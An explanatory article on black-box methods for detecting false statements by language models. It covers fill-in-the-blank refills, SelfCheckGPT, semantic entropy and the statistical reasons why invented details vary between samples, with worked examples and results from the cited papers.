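# Fill-in-the-blank and self-contradiction probes for detecting false statements by language models

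## What the probes do and the problem they address

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Fill-in-the-blank and self-contradiction probes test for these false statements. A tester hides one detail in a sentence the model has written and asks the model to fill it in again, or gets the model to dispute its own claim. If the model's two answers contradict each other, the tester knows that at least one is false without looking anything up.

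In *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) illustrate the steps with an example. They had an early version of ChatGPT write a description of William T. Freeman, a computer vision researcher at MIT. After an opening sentence about his field, ChatGPT wrote, "He was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States." A small language-analysis program broke this sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, and the researchers removed the object. They then gave ChatGPT the opening sentence and the gap "(He; was born; _)" and asked it to write a next sentence that filled the gap. This time it gave his birth year as 1960. They then showed ChatGPT both sentences and asked whether they contradicted each other, and it said they did. Finally, they had it remove the conflicting part, which left only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States.

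Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. The probe could show only that 1955 and 1960 could not both be right. When Mündler and colleagues checked ChatGPT's contradictions by hand, they found that both sentences were false in 63.1% of them, so replacing the first answer with the second would be a poor way to correct a text.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer, with tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, to a prompt Q is therefore a product in which every factor depends on all the text before it:

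P(answer | Q) = P(a₁ | Q) × P(a₂ | Q, a₁) × P(a₃ | Q, a₁, a₂) × …

Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides each score by the temperature T before applying the softmax, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose three candidate birth years have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first year's probability rises to 87% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 51% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the program always takes the top-scoring token. Mündler and colleagues generated their descriptions at temperature 1.0, the default in OpenAI's programming interface at the time, and had ChatGPT fill the gap at temperature 0. The first date therefore comes from a random draw, while the refill (the new answer for the missing detail) is whatever the model scores highest given the new prompt.

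Resampling means running the same prompt again at a temperature above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in the autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have had no particular reason to doubt it, but comparing all three shows that at least two are wrong.

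### Why test without outside sources or access to the model

For these tests, a false statement is a claim in generated text that is factually wrong, however plausible it sounds. Most of the literature calls this a hallucination, but in *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or input. On their definition, a model that repeats a wrong date from its training text has made a factual error without hallucinating. The broader sense is more useful here because the date misleads a reader who relies on it, whichever definition is used.

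Looking up a claim, such as a date, in a database can expose an error only if the database covers that claim, as Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) point out in *SelfCheckGPT*, and generated text often includes details that no convenient source records. Mündler and colleagues measured how often this happens with ChatGPT's self-contradictions. Their annotators checked the relevant Wikipedia articles, including translated ones where these had more information, and then searched the web. For 35.2% of the self-contradictions, they found no text that would settle the matter. This figure probably overstates the difficulty for claims in general, because it covers only details on which the model had already contradicted itself.

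Another option is to look for signs of uncertainty in the model's own workings. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detection methods, sorts them by how much access to the model they need. White-box methods read the network's internal computations, gray-box methods need the token probabilities, and black-box methods need only text. Customers who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see its internals, and Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, note that such services typically reveal the probabilities of only a few top candidates for each token. The Freeman test is a strict black-box probe because it also used no outside source.

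### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul and colleagues designed SelfCheckGPT to work under the same two restrictions, but their method regenerates the whole text. Two unfinished sentences illustrate the idea. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training data often mentions Messi puts most of the probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", it spreads the probability over many professions. Repeated sampling should then give the same profession for Messi nearly every time and many different professions for Smith.

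In the experiments, GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, generated a passage about a person at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1.0. In the version that worked best, a language model compared each sentence of the original with each new passage and answered whether the passage supported the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 answers are no and the rest are yes, the sentence scores 0.75. Checking a passage of eight sentences, about the average length in the test, takes 20 new passages and 160 comparisons.

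The test material was 238 GPT-3 passages totalling 1,908 sentences. Human annotators labelled 39.9% of the sentences as entirely wrong, 33.1% as partly wrong and 27.0% as accurate.

Reading the results takes a few standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that really are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. If 20 sentences in 100 are false and a detector flags 25, of which 15 are false, its precision is 60% and its recall 75%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here about 67%. All three depend on how high a score must be before the detector raises a flag. Two other measures take in every possible threshold at once:

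- AUC-PR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Random guessing earns roughly the share of items that the detector is looking for, so a high value means little until one knows that share.
- AUROC is the chance that a random false item gets a higher score than a random true one. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector 1, whatever the mix of true and false.

Manakul and colleagues reported AUC-PR on a scale of 0 to 100. The methods they compared included a gray-box score, the average negative log-probability that GPT-3 assigned to the tokens of each sentence.

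| Sentences to find | Random guessing | GPT-3's token probabilities | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely or partly wrong | 72.96 | 83.21 | 93.42 |
| Entirely wrong, leaving out passages that were pure invention | 29.72 | 38.89 | 53.19 |
| Accurate | 27.04 | 53.97 | 67.09 |

SelfCheckGPT beat the token probabilities on all three tasks, even though it uses less information. Its AUC-PR of 93.42 overstates how well it detects errors, because nearly three quarters of the sentences were wrong. Munakata, Fukui and Mohri (2024), in *A Multiple-Fill-in-the-Blank Exam Approach for Enhancing Zero-Resource Hallucination Detection*, reran the method on almost the same sentences with five regenerated texts instead of 20. They got an AUC-PR of 91.55 but an AUROC of only 0.78. They added AUROC because AUC-PR comes out too high when a detector produces few distinct scores, and the average of five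 yes-or-no answers can take only six values.

Detecting false statements has not become easier with newer models. Li and colleagues tested two versions of SelfCheckGPT that need less computation, again with five samples, on question-answering tasks. The AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.74 for two Llama models from Meta and between 0.60 and 0.63 for two Qwen3 models from Alibaba. These results are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones, which came from writing biographies, but 0.60 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

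### When the new text tells a different story

Some of SelfCheckGPT's problems arise because it regenerates the whole passage. Munakata and colleagues give the example of a passage about Hisashi Iwakuma, a Japanese baseball pitcher. The original text contained a false sentence, that he had played for the Tokyo Yakult Swallows, followed by a true one, that he was a three-time All-Star in the Japanese league and won the Sawamura Award, a prize for pitchers, in 2008.

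In one regenerated text, Iwakuma spent most of his career with the Orix Buffaloes and the Seattle Mariners and won the Sawamura Award for 2011. Another mentioned the Mariners, then described him as a student at Toyo University who was the most valuable player of a college league from 2003 to 2005, when the real Iwakuma was already pitching professionally. Neither text mentioned his All-Star selections, so a checker asked whether the second text supports the true sentence can only answer no, which makes the true sentence more likely to be flagged.

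In a storyline change, the new text covers different facts, so the sentences no longer have counterparts to compare. This happens because each token a model generates depends on all the earlier ones, so a different opening affects everything after it. Sometimes the model merely picks another topic. At other times an early false statement leads to more, which Munakata and colleagues, following earlier work, call snowballing. They also found that detection accuracy declined noticeably from the second sentence onward, as one would expect if the storylines diverge.

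More samples would not fix this. If only a quarter of the regenerated texts mention some fact, a sentence stating it will score about 0.75 or more, even if the model reliably gets the fact right when it comes up. The score is an average over the texts, so drawing 100 of them would make it steadier but not lower. The checker could in principle treat silence differently from disagreement. One version of SelfCheckGPT uses a classifier that sorts pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral, and "neutral" would naturally fit a passage that does not mention the fact. Manakul and colleagues dropped that label when computing the score, so the score depends only on the balance between entailment and contradiction, even when the passage is about something else.

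Keeping the sentence fixed and hiding one detail avoids most of this problem. In the Freeman test, the gap called for a birth date, so ChatGPT could not write about Freeman's students or prizes instead, and two birth dates for one man are easy to compare. Mündler and colleagues hide one detail at a time, while Munakata and colleagues hide many throughout the text and have the model fill them all in.

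### From the cloze test to the probe

The fill-in-the-blank form comes from the cloze test, which Wilson Taylor described in 1953 and language teachers still use to see whether pupils can restore missing words from context. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) used it to test language models for factual knowledge. Their test set, LAMA, converts stored facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence) into sentences with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and records how highly a model ranks the right word among some 21,000 candidates. The largest version of BERT, a Google model trained to restore masked words, did best of the models they tried. Because a different wording sometimes produced a better answer, they concluded that the test gives a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model contains. According to the review *Relational World Knowledge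 Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), later experiments found that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when testers added irrelevant statements or negations to the prompts, and that some of its correct answers were guesses based on superficial cues in the wording.

LAMA checks a model's answers against recorded facts, such as Dante's birthplace. The Freeman test instead compares the model's answer with its own earlier sentence. It therefore needs no outside source, but a matching answer is weaker evidence that the model is right than it would be in LAMA. If ChatGPT had filled the blank with 1955, its two sentences would have agreed, but both would have been wrong by two years.

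## Why invented details change when the model is asked again

Whether a refill matches the original depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Let p(v) be the probability that the model fills the blank with the value v. If a tester samples the original and the refill independently from this distribution, both come out as v with probability p(v) × p(v). Adding this up over all values gives the chance that the two agree:

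P(agreement) = Σ p(v)²

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birth month and guesses each month with probability 1/12. The probability that two guesses match is 12 × (1/12)² = 1/12, so the refill contradicts the original 11 times in 12. A model that gives one month a probability of 0.98 contradicts itself only about 4% of the time.

Once the original text exists, only the probability of the value in that text matters. Each refill repeats it with probability p(v), so for k independent refills:

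P(all k refills agree with v) = p(v)^k

The chance that refills match an answer depends on how often the model gives that answer, regardless of whether it is true. If the model gives a false answer with probability 0.95, five refills will all match it 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). If the model gives a true answer with probability 0.7, at least one of five refills will conflict with it 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

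The temperature also affects these rates. With the three candidate birth years from the earlier example, which had scores of 2, 1 and 0, two sampled answers conflict 23% of the time at temperature 0.5, 49% at temperature 1 and 61% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the same prompt gives essentially the same answer every time, however unsure the model is. Mündler and colleagues sampled the original but took the refill at temperature 0, so if both prompts gave the same distribution, the two answers would agree whenever the original was the top-scoring value. The probability of that is never less than Σ p(v)², the probability that two sampled answers agree. If one year has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each, two sampled answers conflict 78% of the time, but a sampled answer conflicts with the top one only 60% of the time. In practice the refill prompt differs from the original,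 which can change the probabilities.

### Choosing a threshold

A tester who flags a sentence at the first conflicting refill will raise many false alarms, as the true answer with probability 0.7 shows. The tester can require more conflicts before raising a flag. With five refills, the number of conflicts follows a binomial distribution in which each refill conflicts with probability 1 − p(v). The chances of a flag are then:

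| Conflicts needed, out of 5 | Month guessed evenly | False answer, p = 0.4 | True answer, p = 0.7 | False answer, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99% | 83% | 23% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 91% | 47% | 2% |
| 3 | 99% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 65% | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Requiring three conflicts instead of one cuts the false alarms on the true answer from 83% to 16% and still catches nearly every guessed month, but it now misses about a third of the false answers with probability 0.4. No threshold helps with the false answer at 0.95, because in every row the detector flags it less often than the true answer at 0.7. Extra refills don't help either. As their number grows, the share that conflicts settles near 5% for this false answer and near 30% for the true one, so the detector becomes more likely to rank the two in the wrong order.

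The best threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability q of being right then scores q − L(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above L/(1 + L). If the penalty is 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for a 3-point penalty and 90% for a 9-point penalty. To apply this rule to a probe, a tester needs a set of already checked statements to measure how often statements with a given number of conflicts are true.

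Penalties of this kind are an established idea and are common in exams for people. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating the penalty in the question itself, so that a model can take it into account when deciding whether to answer. They also measured the trade between misses and false alarms on four leading models of the time, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer stood. Otherwise the model declined to answer. The published scores, with and without a penalty for errors, imply these results:

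| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and between 14% and 27% of the right ones. It removed only a third of Claude Opus 4.5's wrong answers. That model declined about a third of the questions even without the check, so the answers it gave may have been the ones it would repeat. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed 10 points of right answers and 19 points of wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. If only accuracy is counted, all four models score worse with the check.

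### Why guesses about rare facts spread out

The probes work only if models concentrate their probability more on true answers than on false ones. In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues give a statistical reason to expect this for "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern. For example, knowing many people's birthdays doesn't help someone guess another person's. The paper's formal model draws the correct answer to each question uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of every other question. In this setup, the training text contains no errors but may include honest statements of ignorance, such as "I don't know Zdan's birthday".

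If the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, the trained model cannot depend on it, so the proof can treat the birthday as if it were drawn at random after training. Whichever date the model guesses then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right (ignoring leap years).

That argument shows that guesses about unseen facts will usually be wrong. The way developers train models should also make these guesses vary. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text, and its loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Suppose the text states the birthday of someone who has not appeared in the training data before. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is ln 365, or about 5.9. If it puts 0.95 on one date and divides the rest evenly among the other 364, its average loss is about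 8.9, because it is nearly always wrong and each wrong guess adds a large loss. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards spreading its guesses when it has no information about the answer. This is a form of calibration, a match between the probabilities a model assigns and how often it is right.

How often does a model have nothing to go on? Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, tied the answer to facts that appear exactly once in the training data. They used an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a large sample concern someone the sample mentions only once, then about a fifth of future examples will concern someone it doesn't mention at all. The facts seen once thus serve to estimate how many remain unseen, and the argument holds even for a model that memorises every fact in its training data. Kalai and colleagues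 extended the result to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and calibration is perfect, the error rate is at least about 18%. If N is only a million, the lower bound falls to 8%.

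The paper also describes a model that comes close to this limit. It memorises every fact it has seen. For other facts, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the training text would, and otherwise guesses evenly among the possible answers. Two of its guesses at an unseen birthday would match once in 365 tries, and three would all differ 99% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday are consistent with even guessing, although three answers are too few to confirm it.

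The *Nature* version drops the birthday trial and opens with an example in which ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion of the abbreviation PGGB. That example shows different models disagreeing, so the 2025 trial better illustrates one model changing its answer. The *Nature* version keeps the bound on facts seen once, and Kalai and colleagues now contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training data and which models rarely get wrong.

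Real models' guesses are a good deal less even than those of the ideal one. In the SimpleQA experiment, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check. Even guessing among only a dozen options would have let through one in twelve. There are several likely reasons:

- Many details follow a pattern. A model that knows nothing about a footballer except a Portuguese surname may put most of its probability on Brazil and repeat that answer whether or not it is true.
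- Some errors have other causes. Book and article references tend to appear in many places, so few of them should be one-offs, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less reliably than a database would.
- Later training can undo the calibration. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. A model that has become overconfident may repeat a guess that it would earlier have varied.

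The argument also assumes that the model will guess rather than decline to answer. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when the prompt did not mention scoring, but only 1.5% when the prompt said that declining would score nothing. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and its wrong ones from 20.8% to 76.7%, so fewer than one in ten of the additional answers were right. An instruction to fill a gap probably has a similar effect, drawing out guesses on details the model would otherwise have declined to give. This is useful in a test but makes the refill a poor source of corrections.

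### Semantic entropy

So far v has stood for a value such as a month. Models answer in sentences, and two sentences can differ in every word but mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measure how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. They sample several answers to a question, ten in their main experiments, and have a language model compare them. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a meaning c is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers in its group, and the semantic entropy of the question x is

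SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of sampled answers in each group can replace P(c | x), which makes the measure a black-box probe. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* gives an example with four answers about the Eiffel Tower. Three place it in Paris, in different words, and one places it in Rome. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and natural logarithms, the semantic entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 0.56. Four answers that all meant Paris would score 0, and four different cities would score ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If no two answers had the same wording, an entropy computed over exact wordings would be 1.39 in all three cases.

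Semantic entropy and the chance of agreement measure much the same thing. Two sampled answers share a meaning with probability Σ P(c)², which is at least e^(−SE). In the Eiffel Tower example, the probability is 0.63 and the lower bound is 0.57. The two are equal when a model's probability is spread evenly across the meanings it can produce.

Scientific American describes Rome as the outlier that the method would flag as a probable error. But the method scores the question as a whole, and the score indicates only that the answers vary. Treating the minority answer as the false one is a further inference, which fails whenever the most common answer is wrong.

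Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. Farquhar and colleagues also adapted it to biographies by turning each claim into questions. But the step that groups answers by meaning can make mistakes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The reference answer was 1998. The program put the year and the full date into separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. A test for contradiction should pass these answers, since both can be true.

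### Unstable answers and false answers

Farquhar and colleagues call an answer a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. An answer can be wrong without being arbitrary, and vice versa.

Their example of an arbitrary answer is about sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes answered G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. If the original text contained G12C, a refill of G12D would contradict a true sentence. A model can also learn an error from its training data. If most of the texts it learned from give the same wrong date, it may give that date in every refill, and semantic entropy is then close to zero. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with such errors, which other researchers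 call self-consistent errors.

If two statements about the same subject at the same point in time contradict each other, at least one of them is false. (Two birth dates for John Smith could both be right if the model has mixed up two people with that name.) The contradiction doesn't show which statement is false. In the Freeman example, both were. In another example from Mündler and colleagues, ChatGPT first placed the PlayStation 4 in the eighth generation of the PlayStation series and then, correctly, in the fourth, so only the original statement was false. In the sotorasib example, the refill could be the false statement.

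Their count gives a rough estimate of how often a flagged original sentence is false. Both statements were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, and at most one was false in the other 36.9%. If the false one was equally likely to be the original or the refill, the original was false in about 82% of all the contradictions. The figure would be higher if the refill was right more often than the original.

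When a model fills in a blank the same way twice, the match does not prove that the statement is true. Its strength as evidence depends on how often the model repeats its false statements, which the tester cannot observe. Suppose that half of a model's statements are true and that the model repeats a true one with probability 0.9. If its false statements are random guesses among the twelve months, each equally likely, a match raises the probability that a statement is true from 50% to 92%. If the model instead repeats its false statements with probability 0.95, a match lowers that probability to 49%.

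## Hiding one detail and asking for it again

Most of what researchers know about single-blank probes comes from a system that Mündler and colleagues presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The system has a generator, which writes the text and later fills the gaps, and an analyser, which compares the two versions of a detail and edits the text. One model can take both roles, as ChatGPT did when it checked its own writing.

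In their conference slides, Mündler and colleagues take ChatGPT's description of Thomas Chapais, a Canadian historian, through the whole procedure:

1. CompactIE, an information-extraction program, picks out the phrases in a sentence that state a fact and links them into triples of subject, relation and object. One triple from the second sentence is (He; was born in; Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec).
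2. The tester deletes the object, then gives the generator the topic, the prefix (the sentences before the one being tested) and the gap "(He; was born in; _)". ChatGPT now writes that Chapais was born in Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, Quebec.
3. The analyser gets the topic, the prefix and both sentences, and explains whether they contradict each other. ChatGPT points out that the birthplaces differ.
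4. The analyser reads its own explanation and concludes with yes or no. Here it concludes with yes.
5. The analyser rewrites the sentence without the disputed detail, which leaves "He was born in Quebec."
6. Once every sentence has gone through these steps, the tester starts again with the revised text, for three rounds in all.

The refill was right this time. Chapais came from Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, on the lower St Lawrence, not Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, which is near Montreal. The analyser had no way to determine which answer was correct, so it removed both. Its verdict was correct, but its explanation wrongly added that the two statements agreed on where Chapais had studied law. The refill, as the slides give it, mentions only his birth.

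The prefix identifies who "he" is and keeps the new sentence in its place in the text. It also exposes the generator to any earlier mistakes. The generator doesn't see the sentences after the gap.

A sentence often yields several triples. ChatGPT's sentence about Chapais's birth also covered his studies, so it could supply a blank for each. But the blank always replaces the object, and the request presents the rest of the triple as true. If a man never sat on a court, asking for the year he retired from it still prompts the generator to give a year. The detail passes if the generator gives the same year both times. If the years differ, the year is removed from the text, but the invented judgeship may remain. Details that CompactIE fails to extract are not tested.

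### How much to fix in advance

The wording of the request for a second sentence decides how many contradictions turn up. Mündler and colleagues tried three other requests on ChatGPT alongside the blank:

| Request for the second sentence | Sentences with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the original sentence | 0.2% |
| Continue the text from the prefix | 5.1% |
| Answer a question about the sentence | 10.3% |
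| Fill the blank | 17.7% |

Asking a model to rephrase a sentence is a poor way to detect false details. The original sentence is in the prompt, so the model copies its details, including false ones, and changes only the words around them.

Free continuation leaves the topic of the next sentence too open for detecting contradictions. After an opening sentence that calls Chapais a historian, ChatGPT can write about his birthplace, his books or his politics, and a sentence about his books can't contradict one about his birthplace. This is the same problem as the storyline change in the first section, but it occurs within a single sentence.

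The question and the blank probably work best because both hide the old answer while keeping the subject. It is less clear why the blank turned up so many more contradictions than the question. With the blank, the relation is fixed and the model writes the next sentence of a text, which may make it more likely to supply a detail than a question would. A set of triples may also cover more of a sentence than a question does. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

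A higher percentage is an improvement only if the extra contradictions come from false sentences. A request that led the model to change true details would also get a high percentage in this table. This is somewhat less of a concern for the fill-in-the-blank request, because both sentences were false in most of ChatGPT's contradictions.

### Deciding whether two sentences conflict

A judge must then decide whether the two sentences can both be true. Two different birthplaces for the same person are easy to recognize as a contradiction. A careless judge may also flag "He was born in 1955" and "He was born in the United States," which differ but don't conflict.

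Mündler and colleagues tested four ways of putting the question to ChatGPT, and scored its verdicts against human labels:

| Instruction to the analyser | F1 |
|---|---|
| Reason step by step, then answer | 67.4% |
| Answer directly | 73.1% |
| Produce several explanations and combine the verdicts | 82.0% |
| Explain first, then conclude with yes or no in a second message | 83.7% |

For comparison, if 17.7% of sentences contained a contradiction, a judge that flagged every sentence would have a precision of 17.7% and a recall of 100%, giving an F1 of about 30%.

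The last method beat the use of several explanations by less than two points, which is too small a difference to mean much, but it needs only one explanation and so takes less computation. Surprisingly, reasoning step by step (the first row) made ChatGPT a worse judge than giving no reasons, while asking it to explain and then conclude made it a much better one. Both instructions put the reasoning before the verdict, so the 16-point gap between them must come from how they word the task or split it up. There is no strong reason to expect the same order from a later model, especially one trained to reason before it answers.

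### Taking the disputed details out

The analyser deletes conflicting information instead of choosing between the versions. This is safer if both versions are usually false, as they were for ChatGPT. But it makes the text vaguer, and it removes a true detail whenever one of the two versions was right.

In the best case, Mündler and colleagues removed 89.5% of the contradictions. If the analyser still finds a contradiction in a sentence after the third round of rewriting, the program deletes the whole sentence. Rewriting had removed 75.8% of the contradictions before this step, and deletion accounted for most of the further gain.

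Repairing the description of Chapais removed errors but also a true fact. ChatGPT had written that he sat in the Senate of Canada from 1908 to 1920, then became a judge of the Quebec Superior Court and retired in 1933. The repair deleted all of this. The Senate dates were wrong, but he did serve as a senator, starting in 1919.

The original also credited him with helping to found the National Battlefields Commission and serving as its first chairman. After the repair, one sentence about the commission's duties remains, but nothing connects it to Chapais.

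The repair missed at least one error. The repaired text, like the original, describes Chapais's *Cours d'histoire du Canada* as a two-volume history of Quebec, but it is an eight-volume history of Canada. Either the probe never blanked out the number of volumes, or ChatGPT's answer for the blank didn't conflict with the original clearly enough for the analyser to act.

These side effects matter because a program could remove every contradiction by deleting the text. Mündler and colleagues therefore designed the repair to keep the text fluent and informative as well. In the text about Chapais, it kept the statements that he was born in Quebec, studied law and was known as an authority on Canadian history.

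### The tests of 2023

The main experiment used 360 texts about 30 subjects, written by four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT (both March 2023 versions), Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat, and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. All four are long out of date, so the percentages below are a poor guide to how often a current model would contradict itself.

Human annotators judged which pairs of sentences were contradictory. They found contradictions in 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, 17.7% of ChatGPT's and 22.9% of Vicuna's. GPT-4 contradicted itself less than Vicuna, but the difference is small considering how much more capable GPT-4 was overall.

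Mündler and colleagues left out subjects that the models refused to write about. This is reasonable, since a refusal contains nothing to test, but the rates therefore apply only to subjects the models were willing to write about. A model that declines to describe obscure people would avoid many contradictions without knowing any more. The number of subjects is also a limitation. Texts about the same person tend to reflect the same gaps in the model's knowledge, so 360 texts about 30 subjects carry less information than 360 texts each about a different subject would.

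For over a third of ChatGPT's contradictions, the annotators found no online text that could settle the matter. This is the best argument for using the probe to supplement fact-checking by search.

### What an F1 of 80% measures

Mündler and colleagues report an F1 of around 80% for their detector. This score measures how well the detector identifies contradictions between pairs of sentences that the probe has already produced, not the share of a text's false statements that it finds. A false sentence does not count as a miss if its refill agrees with it.

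For example, suppose 300 of 1,000 sentences by ChatGPT are false, and the probe triggers contradictions in 177 of the 1,000. On the rough estimate from the last section, the original sentence is false in 82% of these, or about 145. An analyser that recognised every contradiction would still miss about 155 of the 300 false sentences. If it recognised 80% of the contradictions, it would catch about 116 of the 300, or 39%.

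The true share depends on how many sentences are false, which the F1 does not measure. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) raises the same objection to self-contradiction methods in general, that many false statements never produce a contradiction. Mündler and colleagues also acknowledge that a model can be consistently wrong.

The F1 is still useful to someone building such a system because it measures the analyser separately. If the analyser scores well but the system still misses most errors, the problem is in the refills, and a better analyser won't help.

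### Why the answer changes even without random sampling

If contradictions came only from random sampling, taking the randomness away should make them disappear.

Mündler and colleagues tried this by having models also generate texts at temperature 0, the setting they already used for the refills. Contradictions were about as frequent as in their usual texts.

With no random draws on either side, the difference has to come from the prompts. The original sentence answers a request such as "Please tell me about Thomas Chapais", and the model arrives at the birthplace in the middle of a sentence whose wording it has chosen itself. The refill answers a request to complete a triple. The two prompts give two probability distributions, p and q, and the chance of a conflict between sampled answers becomes

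P(conflict) = 1 − Σ p(v) × q(v)

The earlier formula is the special case in which p and q are the same.

A small shift in probabilities between the original prompt and the fill-in-the-blank prompt can change the model's answer. Suppose the model assigns 1955 a probability of 0.40 and 1960 a probability of 0.35 under the original prompt, but 0.36 and 0.39 when filling the gap. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will write 1955 in the text and 1960 in the gap. If it instead assigns the right year a probability of 0.98, and the new prompt lowers this only to 0.95, its answer stays the same. A change of wording therefore tends to change low-confidence answers, which is what a tester wants, although some of those answers are true.

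Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence with another kind of rewording in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They added expressions of uncertainty to their requests and compared the responses. The models' responses stayed consistent when they were factual and tended to change when they were not. A score based on this consistency predicted factual accuracy better than the methods they tested that use a model's internal information.

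Repeating an identical gap at temperature 0 therefore gives a tester no new evidence, whereas rewording the gap would. But if the form of the request changes the answer, the measured rate of contradictions depends partly on the prompt. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* lists this sensitivity to prompting as a weakness of the approach. The table of four requests shows the effect, with the same model contradicting itself in 0.2% or 17.7% of its sentences depending on what the tester asked for.

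### The price of checking every detail

Detection used 79 times as many tokens as writing the text, which would be 23,700 tokens for a 300-token text. The refills would make up less than 4% of that. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025), which reuses the data from Mündler and colleagues, a newly sampled sentence for the ChatGPT texts averages about 43 tokens, so twenty refills of that length come to about 860 tokens.

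Much of the rest is probably repetition. To test the tenth sentence, the generator and the analyser both have to reread the first nine. In a text of ten sentences with 30 tokens each, the prefixes add up to 1,350 tokens. With two gaps per sentence, and three requests per gap for the refill, the explanation and the verdict, the models read 8,100 tokens of prefix, or 27 times the length of the text. This total excludes instructions and explanations.

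The total length of the repeated prefixes also grows roughly with the square of the text's length. For a text of 20 such sentences, the prefixes total 5,700 tokens, more than four times the total for a text half as long. The method is therefore practical for a short biography, but a long report takes a lot of computation unless the tester checks only selected sentences or shortens the prefix.

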